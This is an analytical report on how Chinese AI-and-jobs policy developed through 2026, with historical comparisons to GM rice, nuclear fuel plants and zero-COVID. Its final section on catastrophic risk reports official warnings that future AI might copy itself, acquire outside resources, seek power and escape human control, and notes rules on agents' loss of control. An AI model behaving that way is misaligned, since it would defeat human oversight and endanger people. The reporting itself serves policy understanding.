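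Meanwhile, the government hardly paused its push for AI adoption. In January 2026 eight government bodies published the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan to put AI into factories. The eight included the CAC, the NDRC and the education ministry, but not the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security. Later that month, that ministry promised its own document on AI and jobs, along with targeted support for employment in key industries, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

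### Arbitrators and courts rule for dismissed workers

China's best-known ruling on AI and jobs came from an arbitrator, though reports often describe it as a court judgment. In December 2025, Beijing's human resources and social security bureau publicised the case of a worker named Liu, whose employer had automated the job and ended the contract.

The company relied on a provision of the Labour Contract Law that lets employers end a contract after "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract depended. As ChinaTalk explains, the arbitrator decided that such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, like a natural disaster or a change in government policy, whereas adopting AI was a voluntary business decision. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000, for unlawful dismissal. The arbitration authority added that employers in this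 position should first try to change the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

The decision has less force than Scanlon suggests by attributing it to a court and comparing the bureau's publication of it to the American system of precedent. Labour disputes in China normally go to arbitration first, and the losing side can usually then go to court. A lawyer in Beijing expected the decision to serve as a reference for local arbitrators and perhaps to influence other provinces, especially in the north, but that would not make it a binding national rule.

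Courts have since reached similar conclusions. At the end of April 2026, Caixin reported that Chinese courts had ruled that companies could not fire workers simply to replace them with AI. Semafor also mentions such a court ruling, along with a separate warning from Beijing to companies not to eliminate roles because of AI. However, the details and the large award that commentators usually quote come from the arbitration.

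Neither kind of ruling stops a company from automating a job, but both make it riskier to dismiss the worker and cite AI as the reason. ChinaTalk points out that companies can get around such protections by using short-term contracts or agency workers, or by not replacing people who leave. Sheehan was also sceptical, because he had never heard of anyone suing an employer when he worked at Chinese companies, until a friend told him that such lawsuits were common and often successful.

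These decisions are best understood as a change in enforcement, because arbitrators and judges were applying existing law. The authorities' choice to promote the Beijing case is more revealing. Sheehan quotes a Xinhua commentary arguing that companies that profit from AI must also protect their workers' jobs. He suspects that officials see the rulings as a way to slow layoffs and gain time, and doubts that the approach would last if companies faced heavy competitive pressure.

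### What the October 2026 guidelines require

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promised to "comprehensively address" the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment. In June the State Council followed it with an employment plan for 2026 to 2030. Huang's *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* reports that this plan prioritised stable employment in labour-intensive industries and promoted AI as a source of new jobs.

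The most detailed policy so far is a set of guidelines from the State Council's General Office, dated 16 October 2026 and published on 23 October. It contains 18 tasks for ministries and provincial governments. Some are firm instructions, while others depend on what local officials or companies choose to do.

| Measure | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Assess employment risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause large job losses in fields subject to market access rules | Required |
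| Assess the employment risks of other AI projects | Required "in light of actual conditions", which leaves officials much discretion |
| Introduce AI first where workers are scarce or jobs are dangerous | Instruction to officials, with no target |
| Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Instruction to officials, with no definition or limit |
| Warn workers before a large AI rollout and help them change jobs | Voluntary for companies |
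| Offer affected workers career advice, training and job referrals | Required for workers who meet existing conditions |
| Pay unemployment insurance on time and in full | Required for insured workers who already qualify |
| Survey AI's effects on jobs and prepare for large-scale unemployment | Required |

The first measure goes furthest beyond the AI Plus plan because it makes some of the assessments compulsory. The market access rules decide which businesses need official permission to operate, so regulators already have an opportunity to ask about jobs. However, the guidelines do not tell regulators to reject a project that would destroy many jobs. They say instead that government departments must organise support for workers who need new jobs. An official could conclude that a robotaxi fleet would put thousands of drivers out of work, approve it anyway, and comply by arranging some retraining.

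Ma Yide, the deputy who asked for compulsory assessments in March 2026, can claim partial success, but the State Council had already called for assessments seven months earlier.

The voluntary measure would probably matter more to workers. The guidelines encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn employees that AI was going to affect their jobs and help them find other work. ChinaTalk reports that iFlytek chairman Liu Qingfeng had proposed a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The October version sets no minimum length and no penalty for companies that ignore it.

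Companies do face some firmer demands. Under the guidelines, officials are to make sure employers respect existing rights to pay, rest and safe working conditions, and to act against employers who misuse algorithms to discriminate or invade workers' privacy. These protections could help people who work alongside AI, but they do little for people AI has replaced.

The guidelines also set no budget for these measures. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the aim as moving from responding to layoffs towards limiting them in advance, which also costs money if it involves retraining people or supporting them between jobs. By comparison, between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support about 1.3 million coal workers who lost their jobs, or roughly 77,000 yuan each. According to ChinaTalk, this money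 helped pay for early retirement, severance and overdue wages in the city of Wuhai, where no petitions were reported. Local governments were supposed to contribute similar amounts, which many could not afford today.

### A call for caution, without public consultation

The instruction about labour-intensive industries got the most attention from China watchers. Farquharson (2026) notes in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that earlier official documents had discussed the risks to employment, but that no body with this much authority had called so clearly for slower adoption. The June plan aimed to keep employment in these industries stable. The October guidelines go further and treat the speed of AI adoption as something officials should control to protect those jobs.

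This caution is still a narrow exception. The same guidelines tell officials to carry out AI Plus in depth, make AI cheaper for small businesses and create new AI occupations. Farquharson reads the caution as an attempt to allow more time for retraining, and thinks the overall policy strongly favours spreading AI. Officials whose superiors want both rapid adoption and stable employment will also have to guess which matters more. Only adoption has numerical targets, so officials will probably favour it where local leaders are keen on AI.

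There is no sign that the State Council consulted the public about the guidelines. The text mentions no consultation, and the 30-day comment requirement did not apply because the guidelines are a policy document, not a law or regulation. A taxi driver who wanted a legal limit on robotaxis, for example, had no formal opportunity to ask for one. Officials may well have consulted economists, companies or the official trade union in private.

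The guidelines order new surveys of how widely companies use AI, which jobs appear or disappear, and which skills employers want, but not of workers' opinions. They also call for better procedures for negotiating over workers' rights, which could give workers a say later, depending on who gets to negotiate.

Xinhua's announcement includes an order for officials to strengthen publicity and create a good "social atmosphere" for employment and entrepreneurship. This continues the reassurance in state media earlier in 2026, but officials now have actual measures to advertise.

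### How worried are people?

The case for public influence depends on people being worried and on officials knowing it. The best evidence on whether officials know comes from two small surveys by Sheehan. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he had about a dozen people who advise the Chinese government and companies on AI rank seven risks over the coming decade by how much each worried them. Effects on jobs came sixth in 2024, a few months before the Wuhan dispute. In 2026 they came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

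Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". The participants were not a random sample, and they may not have ranked the risks according to what they believed. In a group of 12, replacing two or three people could also change the order. A ranking shows only relative concern, so jobs could have moved up partly because other risks came to seem less pressing. But a jump from sixth to second is large, and it matches the change in official documents. It shows that people close to policymaking had become worried about jobs, but not that public concern was the cause.

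Surveys of ordinary people are larger but harder to interpret. In August 2026, Tencent's survey unit and researchers at Fudan University reported that 62.0% of respondents feared being replaced by people who understood AI better, according to China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作?* ("Will AI Take Our Jobs?", 2026). Fewer, 54.3%, felt uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their own jobs. Zhuang (2026), in *AI进入职场,真正要面对的可能不是机器* ("As AI Enters the Workplace, the Real Challenge May Not Be Machines"), gives the sample as 6,691 people who had taken part in two rounds of the survey.

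Workers who fear losing out to a colleague with better AI skills may want training, which the government is happy to offer, while those who fear being replaced by AI itself may want limits on automation, which the government is much less willing to impose. The fear of better-skilled colleagues was more common and is also more convenient for Tencent, which sells AI products, but more than half of respondents also reported a fear of being replaced by AI.

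In other polls, the Chinese public appears optimistic about AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Asterisk, an American magazine, quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the gap between young people in the two countries to their different economic outlooks and job prospects.

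These results are compatible with widespread fear about jobs, because people can think AI is good for the country and still worry about their own work. The Asterisk article traces this combination to the 1990s, when China restructured its state-owned companies and more than 24 million workers lost their jobs by the end of 1999. Many people who lived through that period concluded that nobody could stop economic change and that the only sensible response was to adapt before others did. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, possibly out of enthusiasm, fear or both. The article's history is plausible, but it can't show how many of today's optimists also fear for their jobs.

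Sheehan thinks officials were slow to worry because, over the same decades, they had watched tens of millions of people lose their jobs while the country became far richer. They had reason to expect growth would also provide for people who lost their jobs to AI. They became less confident when the recovery after the Covid lockdowns disappointed ordinary wage earners.

Some reports in October 2026 went further and suggested that AI had overtaken the environment as a public worry in China. For example, *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (Wong, 2026), published by the Chiang Rai Times, a news site in Thailand, describes anxiety about automation as eclipsing environmental priorities. It is unclear which poll, if any, the claim comes from. It is too weak to use as evidence until someone identifies a poll, with its question and sample. The article also appeared five days after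 the guidelines, so it couldn't have influenced them.

### What made the government act?

The evidence that public anger changed policy is strongest for the early stages. Several of Sheehan's contacts independently named the Wuhan dispute as a turning point, and the reported freeze followed within months. The link to the October guidelines is weaker because they came more than two years later, and by then officials had several other reasons to act.

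Fear of unrest is hard to separate from public anger, because officials expect anger to lead to unrest. The wording of the guidelines suggests that this fear mattered. The State Council told officials to add AI to their existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment, draw up contingency plans, and respond jointly to AI-related risks in "labour relations", a term that covers disputes between workers and employers. The emphasis on labour-intensive industries also makes sense if leaders are worried about protests, because these industries employ many people who could lose their jobs at once.

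Employers may have influenced the leadership more directly. Semafor, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a vice premier as "shaken" after China's largest employers warned him, apparently in 2025, about AI's potential impact on their workforces. Sheehan separately heard a rumour that He Lifeng, a vice premier who ran the NDRC until 2023, had become personally worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study. The two stories may be about the same man. If the first story is right, a few executives may have alarmed the leadership more than thousands of posts about robotaxis did, because they knew their own staffing plans and could speak to a vice premier in person.

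Economists gave similar warnings. Cai Fang, one of China's most prominent labour economists, argued in February 2026 that AI would increasingly replace human work. According to Scanlon, Cai wanted the government to spend more on social support, explore a universal basic income and subsidise valuable but not very productive work, such as the performing arts. In October, Cai told a conference that policies should be in place before the impact arrived, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

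The guidelines contain some of Cai's recommendations, such as promoting service jobs and ways of working in which people and AI collaborate, but they don't include a basic income. This suggests that the government took the economists' analysis of the problem more seriously than their most expensive proposal. Xi has repeatedly criticised generous welfare states, warning in 2022 of the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", so it was always going to be difficult to win support for cash payments.

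Weak consumption gave leaders another reason to worry about layoffs, even if nobody complained. Many of the economists whose views Farquharson reviewed fear a vicious circle in which companies with too few customers use AI to cut their wage bills, workers then have less to spend, and companies lose even more customers. The labour market was already weak. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025, a record under the measure China introduced after the 2023 peak, and was still 16.9% in March 2026.

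However, a government mainly trying to raise consumption would probably have given workers money. The guidelines instead offer training, advice and existing insurance, which are better suited to keeping people employed and calm. Some economists doubt that even these measures will work. Farquharson describes a funding gap for retraining and cites one economist's warning that social security reforms could take 10 to 20 years.

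Most likely, public anger got officials' attention, and employers and economists convinced them that the danger was real and would spread beyond taxis. Leaders might well have produced some employment plan without the Wuhan dispute, since weak demand and high youth unemployment were problems anyway. The caution about labour-intensive industries is probably the public's clearest contribution. Companies had little reason to ask for it, it conflicts with the adoption targets, and it protects the sort of workers behind the Wuhan dispute.

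### Did policy change, or did it only become gentler?

Until 2025, China had no significant national policy on AI and jobs. By late 2026, officials had to assess some AI projects for their effects on employment, arbitrators and courts had made it harder for employers to justify dismissals by citing AI, and the State Council had asked for slower adoption in some industries. The assessments began as a phrase in a plan, then became an optional standard, and finally a requirement for certain projects. These measures suggest that the government wanted to do more than calm people down, which it could have tried to do with newspaper articles alone.

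The counterargument is that none of this changed the main goal. The targets of 70% and 90% remain, and no measure prevents a company from replacing its staff. The measures that would cost companies most are voluntary, and the government has set aside no money for workers. Some of the promised new jobs are also poor substitutes. The state promotes jobs as data annotators and AI trainers, but Farquharson found people on social media complaining that this work was repetitive, badly paid and without prospects, and that employers didn't value the training certificates.

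Chinese officials supported AI-generated "microdramas", very short series made for phones, as a source of jobs. The microdramas then saturated the market, and audiences objected. The state has recently given some support to human actors, which Farquharson interprets as its usual response to overcapacity in an industry rather than a retreat from AI.

China's goal of adopting AI throughout the economy was never negotiable. On balance, fear of job losses did change policy, but mostly on how fast AI should spread and how companies should treat the workers it replaces. This influence still matters, since a delay of a few years could let an older driver reach retirement or a younger one train for other work. It depends, however, on local officials being willing to delay projects that their superiors also want them to promote.

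The benefits are uneven as well. Drivers and factory workers may get a slower rollout, because the State Council wants caution in their industries. Laid-off programmers like Fei Zhaojun probably don't get that protection. They can challenge an unlawful dismissal and apply for retraining, but their employers decide whether to warn them.

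## When has public opposition changed Chinese national policy before?

It is too early to tell whether the government's measures on AI and jobs will last, but older disputes over genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and the zero-COVID policy provide a longer record. The state made some concession in each, though it is often unclear whether public opposition was the reason.

### How public pressure reaches the national agenda

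Political scientist Shaoguang Wang's *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008) describes six ways an issue can reach China's leaders. The six ways differ in who raises the issue and how much the public takes part.

| Who raises the issue | Little public participation | Much public participation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Closed door: leaders decide among themselves | Mobilisation: leaders decide, then rally the public |
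| Advisers | Inside access: advisers persuade leaders privately | Reach-out: advisers use public opinion to overcome opposition inside the government |
| Citizens | Outside access: citizens write to leaders | Popular pressure: citizens stir up public opinion to force a change |

Popular pressure starts with a small group of people who know and care a lot about a problem. Leaders feel real pressure only if the general public becomes interested too, and most people soon lose interest. The process usually takes years, but a disaster or scandal, which Wang calls a focusing event, can shorten it to weeks.

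Wang's best example is the case of Sun Zhigang, a young man who was beaten to death in a Guangzhou detention centre on 20 March 2003 after he couldn't show the right identity document. A student wrote about his death on an online forum for journalists. A Guangzhou newspaper investigated and published the story on 25 April, and it spread across the internet. On 20 June the State Council abolished the system for detaining migrants and sending them home, which was more than 40 years old. Local papers had run at least six critical reports on the same system in 2000 and 2001, before many people were online, but few readers noticed.

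The speed of the change makes the cause unusually clear. Wang accepts that researchers can normally only guess at the effect of popular pressure from the order of events, but also says that in almost all policy areas public criticism came three to five years before the policy changed and contributed to the change "beyond doubt". "Beyond doubt" is too confident, because leaders could have noticed the same problems themselves in those years.

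The model also comes from a freer period. Wang thought popular pressure was growing because of commercial newspapers, the internet, new associations and people's greater awareness of their own interests. The Party has since tightened its control over newspapers, the internet and associations, so a campaign like the one in 2003 would be harder to run today.

Whether pressure changes policy also depends on how much resistance it meets. Wu (2018), in *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, traced four national policies and described change as a conflict that expands until pressure overcomes resistance. A little pressure may therefore be enough if nobody powerful opposes the change.

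### GM rice: approved as safe, never widely planted

China allowed commercial production of four GM crops, including cotton and tomatoes, in 1997 and 1998 without noticeable opposition, according to Xiao and Kerr (2022), in *Biotechnology in China*. Opposition began after August 2009, when the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two kinds of insect-resistant rice and one kind of maize. The certificates meant that the research was complete, but growers still needed further approval to plant the crops commercially.

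The ministry did not at first publish its safety studies or name the members of the committee that had approved the rice. This secrecy drew growing criticism on social media, according to *Does China have a public debate on genetically modified organisms?*. Jia (2010) reported in *Chinese Green Light for GM Rice and Maize Prompts Outcry* that more than a hundred intellectuals and prominent officials also protested. Supporters of GM crops told Jia that the opposition was unlikely to stop the rice.

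From 2010, rumours spread that genetically modified (GM) maize lowered students' sperm counts and that the agriculture ministry's own kindergartens avoided GM cooking oil. In 2012 a journal published the results of a GM rice experiment involving 80 Chinese children, and campaigners accused the researchers of using the children as lab rats.

*Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) compiles surveys that show how far opinion turned against GM food. Supporters outnumbered opponents in eight of the nine surveys from 2002 to 2011, but opponents outnumbered supporters in all eight from 2012 to 2016. The paper's own survey of 2,063 people in 2016 found 11.9% in favour and 41.4% against. In the same survey, 13.8% agreed that GM technology might be American bioterrorism against China and that patriots should oppose it, and only 11.7% accepted the agriculture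 ministry's assurances as authoritative.

None of these numbers is precise. Cui gave the 2016 questionnaire to people attending Cui's finance course, and the earlier surveys mostly covered single cities. But the change of direction is probably real, because it appears in so many of the surveys.

In response, the agricultural authorities issued no new safety certificates for genetically modified crops between 2010 and 2013, "to ease public concern and maintain social stability", according to Mu, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Initiating the commercialization of genetically modified staple crops in China*. The rice certificates expired in August 2014. The ministry later renewed them for five years, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, but commercial planting didn't follow.

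This is fairly good evidence that public opposition mattered, since Mu and colleagues' article came partly from a testing centre under the agriculture ministry. Genetic Literacy Project's *Can the Chinese government overcome public mistrust of GMOs?* (2015) also quotes Cong Cao, an expert on Chinese science policy, as saying that public resistance had made the leadership hesitant. But the government never explained the delay, and Xiao and Kerr call the channel by which critics might have influenced it "opaque".

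Other factors may have delayed GM crops. Dialogue Earth's *GM in China* reports that some people blamed weak regulation, and others pointed out that China already grew nearly enough ordinary rice. Mu and colleagues blame part of the later delay on the lack of a procedure for approving GM maize and soybean varieties. But the ministry rewrote the relevant rules in 2022, once the government wanted the crops planted, so the missing procedure was probably a result of official caution as well as a cause of delay.

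### The state waited, then planted maize and soybeans

The government kept funding GM research while it held back the rice, with $3.8 billion budgeted for a programme that ran from 2008 to 2020. From 2014 it also sent scientists and regulators to persuade the public that GM food was safe. In Wang's terms, the state responded to popular pressure with mobilisation.

Mu and colleagues say that this outreach gradually made people more favourable to GM food, but the surveys up to 2016 do not show this. *Building Technological Legitimacy*, a more recent study of how to promote GM food, describes persistent scepticism. The government may have gone ahead mainly because public anger had faded with time, or because it needed the crops more than before.

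The ministry certified GM maize again in December 2019, along with soybeans. It ran pilot plantings of both from 2021, and commercial growing started in 2023. By 2024, farmers were growing these crops on about 700,000 hectares. *China ramps up GM corn planting* (Chu and Cao, 2025) reported that GM maize would cover roughly 3 million hectares in 2025, four to five times the previous year's figure. Another projection for 2025 was nearer 2 million. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, says in its *Report Highlights Asia and Oceania Agricultural Biotech Adoption in 2024* (2026) that the expansion is accelerating.

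Rice is still the exception. Xiao and Kerr expected no commercial GM rice soon because the public opposed it and China could feed itself without it. The planting programme that Mu and colleagues describe covers only maize and soybeans. The ministry certified a gene-edited rice in December 2024, according to ISAAA's *China Issues New and Renewed Biosafety Certificates for GE and Gene-edited Crops* (2025). However, gene-edited crops contain no foreign genes, and the ministry has separate, easier rules for them. Opposition may therefore have helped delay GM maize by about a decade and GM rice by more than 15 years.

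China kept importing GM soybeans throughout the dispute despite public opposition, and its total soybean imports passed 100 million tonnes in 2020. Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* estimates that replacing even 80 million tonnes with homegrown soybeans at current yields would take about a third of China's arable land. The public disliked both GM rice and GM soybeans, but the government gave way only on the rice, which it could do without. People may also have minded the soybeans less, since much of the crop goes to feed animals.

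Few influential people fought for GM rice. Xiao and Kerr point out that the state had funded most of the research, so scientists mainly wanted the grants to continue, and China had no large private seed companies lobbying to sell the crop. A campaign against AI would face far more resistance from companies.

### Nuclear power: protesters stopped sites, not the programme

In Heshan, part of the city of Jiangmen in Guangdong province, residents objected to a planned $6 billion plant to process uranium into reactor fuel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy in a Changing China*, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had signed agreements with the Jiangmen government at the end of March 2013, after a year-long study that also considered 40 other locations. The Heshan government announced the plan on 4 July.

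Industry experts thought such a plant posed little danger, much less than a reactor, but they didn't convince people in Jiangmen, according to Scientific American's *Public Trust Crisis Threatens China's Nuclear Ambitions*. Hundreds of residents marched on 12 July. The next day, the Heshan government said in a one-line statement that it would "respect the public opinion" and drop the project, according to DW's *No to uranium-enrichment plant* (2013).

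Something similar happened in August 2016 in Lianyungang, a coastal city north of Shanghai, which the same company and Areva, a French firm, were considering for a plant to recover usable uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Thousands of people gathered outside government offices over a weekend and clashed with police, according to AFP's *China city 'suspends' Sino-French nuclear project after protests* (2016). By Wednesday the city had promised to "temporarily suspend" the search for a site.

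Dialogue Earth describes this as the usual pattern for such disputes: news of a project gets out, people protest, and the government orders a halt. A nuclear scientist quoted by the Taipei Times (2016) thought Lianyungang's quick retreat was a bad sign for the whole industry.

But neither concession gave up much. In Lianyungang, the partners hadn't finished negotiating their contract (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Local protests in China against future reprocessing plant*, 2016). NS Energy reported that five other provinces were still under consideration. China also began building smaller reprocessing plants of its own in Gansu, a thinly populated province in the northwest. The protesters kept the plants away from their homes, as they had asked, but the country still set out to reprocess nuclear fuel.

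The long halt to inland nuclear power stations was a real change in national policy. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new reactors. It resumed approvals in late 2012, but only for sites on the coast. From 2022 to 2025 it approved about ten reactors a year, none of them inland.

This halt is much harder to credit to the public. The State Council acted before any large campaign could have formed in China, and officials had their own good reason to worry about an accident on a river that supplies drinking water to millions. Public fear may have helped keep the halt in place, but the quick concessions in Heshan and Lianyungang aren't evidence of that, because city governments made them to get crowds off their streets.

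### Did protests end zero-COVID?

Under zero-COVID, the authorities tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The policy was popular at first because it kept deaths low and let the economy recover in late 2020. After the more infectious Omicron variant began spreading widely in March 2022, the controls became unpredictable and very costly.

In November, workers at an iPhone factory in Zhengzhou fought with police. On 24 November, a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, in the far west, and many people believed that lockdown barriers had stopped the victims from escaping. On 27 and 28 November, tens of thousands protested in major cities and on some 75 university campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero Covid trap* (2022). Many held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship.

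The police dispersed the protesters, and officials searched for "foreign forces" behind them. The China scholar Patricia Thornton thinks the officials misread the protests, because the protesters were unorganised and most of them probably were not trying to oppose the state more broadly. On 7 December the government cut testing, made lockdowns a last resort and scrapped health codes in most places, as The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) describes. The government has never returned to zero-COVID.

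The government has not said that the protests influenced it. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that the protests were a major reason the leadership loosened controls faster. Deng knows how the Party works, but he now lives in the United States and seems to have based this view on Xi's speeches and the timing. The timing does suggest a link, since the national announcement came only nine days after the last big protests.

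However, the government had already started loosening its controls. The Spectator describes an official Xinhua timeline in which the leaders held a special meeting on easing controls on 10 November, more than two weeks before the protests. Xinhua had an obvious motive to leave out the protesters, but the government also publicly released 20 measures to relax its controls on 11 November.

The virus was also spreading despite the controls. The Spectator concludes that even Xinhua's flattering account shows that the state could no longer contain Omicron. If so, leaders could only end the policy or watch it fail after even harsher lockdowns.

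Economic pressure also pushed the leaders toward reopening. Liu (2022), in *China after zero-COVID*, argues that reopening was essential to restore the growth on which the Party's legitimacy depends. The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) suggests that the leaders had been waiting for a good moment to put the economy first, and wanted the worst of the infections to be over before the legislature met in March 2023.

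Economic damage alone doesn't explain why zero-COVID ended that week. The protests may explain the timing better, since the change was so sudden and poorly prepared. But an article in China Leadership Monitor attributes the poor preparation to the Party congress of October 2022, because the leaders wanted nothing to disrupt it. Omicron and the economy had probably doomed the policy already, and the protests brought its end forward by weeks or perhaps months. This still had a large effect, sparing hundreds of millions of people further lockdowns. It also left less time to vaccinate the elderly before the virus reached them.

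### What made the government give way?

The table compares the three disputes on five conditions that might explain the outcome. For nuclear power it uses the two fuel plants, because the public's role in the inland halt is so uncertain.

| Condition | GM rice | Nuclear fuel plants | Zero-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | None, but people feared for their health | None yet, but people feared for their safety | Lockdowns and lost income |
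| Collective action | Petitions and online campaigns | Street protests in one place | Street protests in many cities at once |
| Who got the blame | The agriculture ministry, scientists and foreign companies | The city government and a state company | The leadership, for a policy Xi had taken credit for |
| Division among officials | Prominent officials objected to the ministry's decision | Cities dropped projects that a national company wanted | Leaders were already discussing a change |
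| Cost of yielding | Low, because China had enough rice | Low, because the company could look elsewhere | Many infections and deaths, but keeping the policy was ruinous too |
| Result | A delay of more than 15 years | A plant moved or shelved | The end of a national policy |

The best-supported explanation is that the government yields when it has little to lose. It gave way when it could do without what people opposed, or when what they opposed was already failing. It held firm on soybean imports, which it needed. That is the only clear refusal among these cases, though, and a fair test would need many more. Disputes in which the public got nothing are easy to overlook because they leave little trace.

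Disagreement among officials probably also helped. In each case, someone inside the state had a reason to side with the public or had already begun to. It is hard to know how much this matters, because public anger may also cause officials to disagree.

Street protest mainly affected how quickly governments responded. City governments dropped the nuclear plants within days, and the national government dropped zero-COVID within two weeks. This fits the experiments in which a hint of collective action made county officials more likely to reply. But opponents of GM food had a lasting effect without large protests, apparently because their hostility lasted for years and leaders feared for social stability.

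Visible harm wasn't necessary in the GM food and nuclear cases. Neither nuclear plant had been built, and Mu and colleagues say that decades of research have found no credible evidence that GM food damages health. But people feared for something familiar, such as their children's food or their own town, and this may have had the same effect as visible harm.

Opponents also didn't have to blame someone other than the Party for policy to change, since the leaders abandoned zero-COVID, which was closely tied to Xi. But blaming someone else probably made opposition safer. People could attack GM food as a foreign plot and sound patriotic, and Xiao and Kerr found that the government did not obviously restrict the debate, whereas people who protested against zero-COVID had to face the police.

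Of the three disputes, GM rice fits Wang's model of popular pressure best. Critics outside the ministry raised the issue, the public took it up, and the pressure lasted for years. But it produced a long pause instead of the new policy the model predicts. Protesters in Heshan and Lianyungang also applied popular pressure, but only to city governments. The Ürümqi fire was a typical focusing event, but leaders had begun to loosen zero-COVID controls before it, so the protests can't have put the issue on their agenda.

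Fear of losing jobs to AI meets most of these conditions. Layoffs are visible, drivers can organise, and people can blame employers instead of the Party. The difficulty is that abandoning rapid AI adoption would mean giving up a national goal that the leadership considers essential. Slowing adoption in a few labour-intensive industries would interfere with that goal much less, and the State Council asked for roughly this in October 2026.

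## Could public worry about catastrophic AI risk move policy?

Many people in China fear losing their jobs to AI, and officials took a while to share that fear. Since 2024, officials have been writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, but most of the public seems to worry more about other things.

### How many people worry about it?

The most useful survey is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. In mid-2025, CISS asked 2,000 adults online how much each of 17 dangers threatened China. About 30% rated "uncontrolled" general or superintelligent AI a high or very high threat, and 38% rated it low or very low. Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th, behind climate change and ahead of nuclear war. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, a related but more concrete danger, ranked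 seventh.

Young Chinese people seem calm about AI in general. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), a survey from summer 2025, 13% of Chinese Gen Z respondents called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 40% in the United States. The question covered all dangers of AI, so probably even fewer felt that strongly about losing control of AI.

No survey seems to have asked Chinese people to compare loss of control with fraud, privacy and jobs, so any ranking has to combine answers to different questions. More than half of respondents in the 2026 Tencent survey feared that AI would replace them at work. The best figure on privacy is old. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that 76.3% of 8,000 respondents saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. Fraud is the hardest to rank because the CISS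 survey included it only in an item on cross-border crime, alongside drug and human trafficking. That item scored slightly higher than uncontrolled AI. Jobs and privacy probably worry many more people than loss of control does, but the comparison with fraud is unclear.

Policy insiders have similar priorities. Sheehan gave his small group of advisers seven options, including catastrophic risk, and in 2026 they ranked it well below misinformation and jobs.

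Students at elite universities who were surveyed in April 2024 were more worried. They ranked existential risk third among their concerns about AI, after surveillance and misinformation, according to a summary of the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 35% supported pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43% opposed it. These students aren't representative of the country, but some will probably go on to build or regulate AI.

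Most of these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when the subject got much more attention in China, so public worry may have grown since they were done. In September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The same day, the news site Guancha explained an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist and warned that humans may well be losing their understanding and control of AI (*OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报*, "OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm", 2026).

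### How loss of control entered official language

An explicit warning first appeared in a technical document. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first AI Safety Governance Framework, released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, said it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and then competing with humans for control.

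The top leadership was vaguer about which risks it meant. At the Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi talked about monitoring risks, giving early warning of them and responding to emergencies. These measures would help with a data leak as well as with an AI system that escaped human control.

Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

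The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has far more authority than the framework but says much less about catastrophe. It calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the only specific risks it lists are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". The plan also calls for exploring ways to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Chinese national policy documents had rarely used. So the government was planning for AI emergencies while encouraging research that could make AI much more powerful.

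In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that put more specific demands on companies. The guidelines cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times reports that developers have to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

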